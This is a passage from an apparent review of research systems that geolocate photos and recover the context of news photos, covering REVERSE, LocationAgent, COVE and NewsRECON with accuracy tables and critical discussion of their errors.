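Full training with search placed more photos within 25 km than training on coordinates alone, but slightly fewer within 750 km. This fits earlier evidence that web search doesn't always help. The gain may also be smaller for private photos, because the image search didn't exclude sites such as Flickr, which can display a photo's coordinates. The researchers saw no sign that this had affected the results. REVERSE did worse on YFCC4k, a set with more everyday scenes, where it placed 27.5% of photos within 25 km, compared with 35.9% for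 the older retrieval system G3.

### A rule against unsupported guesses

A system can also control how a model uses evidence without retraining it. *LocationAgent* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, January 2026) divides the work into three roles. A "Reasoner" decides what to investigate, an "Executor" runs the tools, and a "Recorder" keeps track of the steps taken, the evidence found and the places still possible. The record is meant to prevent repeated searches and made-up evidence, which can occur when a model loses track of a long process.

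The prompt requires retrieved evidence for every prediction and forbids unsupported guesses. The researchers tested the system, which was built on ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision, on 300 photos from China that people had managed to locate.

| Tools available | Right city | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 47.7% |
| Text search, but no image search | 49.7% | 43.7% |
| Image search, but no text search | 75.3% | 76.2% |
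| Both | 84.7% | 82.0% |

With text search but no image search, the system did worse than the model without tools. The researchers blame vague queries such as "cities with supertall skyscrapers", combined with the rule that the answer had to be based on the search results. Requiring a model to cite evidence can therefore make it replace a better guess of its own with a poor search result. The system did much better with image search, perhaps partly because the test photos came from the internet and the search may have found some of the originals.

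The rule against guessing apparently didn't lead to refusals, since the paper reports that all 300 answers were within 200 km. Some of its figures contradict each other, however. It reports that the coordinates always fell in the correct city and always matched the city the system named, yet the named city was correct only 84.7% of the time. The gain is large enough that image search probably helped, but the paper measured accuracy, not how often answers lacked support.

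### Finding the original context of a news photo

For a news photo, the best evidence is a page where it was published. *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) uses such pages to reconstruct a photo's context and then checks whether a caption fits it.

COVE runs a reverse image search and keeps the captions from pages whose pictures are similar enough to the photo. It also looks for people and landmarks on Wikipedia and has a VLM describe the photo. The language model Llama 3 then uses this evidence to answer questions about the photo's source, date, location, people, objects and event, and why it was taken. It is told to answer "Unknown" when the evidence doesn't contain the answer.

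If the date or location is still unknown, COVE tries to infer it from the other details. For example, it can look up the date of an identified event on Wikipedia. This is reasonable if the event is right, but if it's wrong, COVE replaces "Unknown" with a precise but wrong date, much as chatbots did with the press photos.

The table compares COVE with an earlier method that relied on reverse image search and the picture itself. Scores are out of 100. The date and location scores are higher when the answer is closer to the correct one, and the source score measures how well the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

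| | News photos, earlier method → COVE | Fact-checked photos, earlier method → COVE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 32.7 → 51.6 | 21.8 → 28.9 |
| Date | 28.9 → 41.5 | 1.8 → 7.0 |
| Source | 3.4 → 8.1 | 0.3 → 0.6 |

COVE almost never found the source of the fact-checked photos, which come mainly from South Asia and East Africa and had all circulated with false captions. For these photos, COVE had only the titles of the web pages, so a system that read the whole page might do better. The scores don't separate wrong answers from "Unknown", so they don't show whether COVE invented sources or properly declined to name them.

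The final step, in which Llama 3 judges whether captions are accurate, depends heavily on finding the right context. Using the context that COVE had found, Llama 3 judged 58.2% of the captions for the fact-checked photos correctly. This was only a little better than chance, since half the captions were accurate, and it rejected two thirds of the accurate ones. When the researchers supplied the true context, it judged 95.9% correctly.

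### When no match exists

Reverse image search returned no pages for 172 of the 624 fact-checked photos. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method designed for such cases, which looks for news articles about the same place or event, even if they don't contain the photo.

NewsRECON uses a collection of 88,859 articles from the New York Times and the Guardian. For each article, a language model wrote captions for pictures that might accompany it. NewsRECON compares the photo with these captions, then reranks the best matches by how well their locations and dates fit. The top article's metadata can serve as the answer, or a VLM can read the top three articles before it answers.

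In tests on New York Times photos, the researchers removed the articles in which the photos originally appeared. The table shows how often three small open VLMs gave the exact recorded location and date, without and with the articles.

| Model | Location | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5% → 35.5% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.4% → 33.9% | 2.0% → 3.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 16.5% → 33.3% | 0.8% → 3.2% |

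On the 172 photos without a match, Qwen2.5-VL-7B with NewsRECON beat COVE by more than 8 points on a 100-point scale that combines date and location.

An article about the right place and time may still describe a different event. The NewsRECON researchers checked 30 articles that their method had labelled as relevant to a training photo. The place and date were right in 90% of cases, but only 11 articles described the event in the photo. Even those 11 might not name the photographer, and NewsRECON isn't designed to identify one.

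The method also always ranks some article first, however poor the match. In the tests it searched only New York Times articles, because the researchers used the Guardian articles only for training. The top article for a photo of a local event in Ethiopia may therefore be about something else. In a sample of 50 photos, the articles led Qwen2.5-VL to correct five wrong locations and abandon six correct ones. The model did better with the articles on the full test set, so the sample isn't representative of the overall effect, but it shows that retrieved articles can introduce new errors. The main results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how often the model presented an unrelated article's details as facts about the photo.
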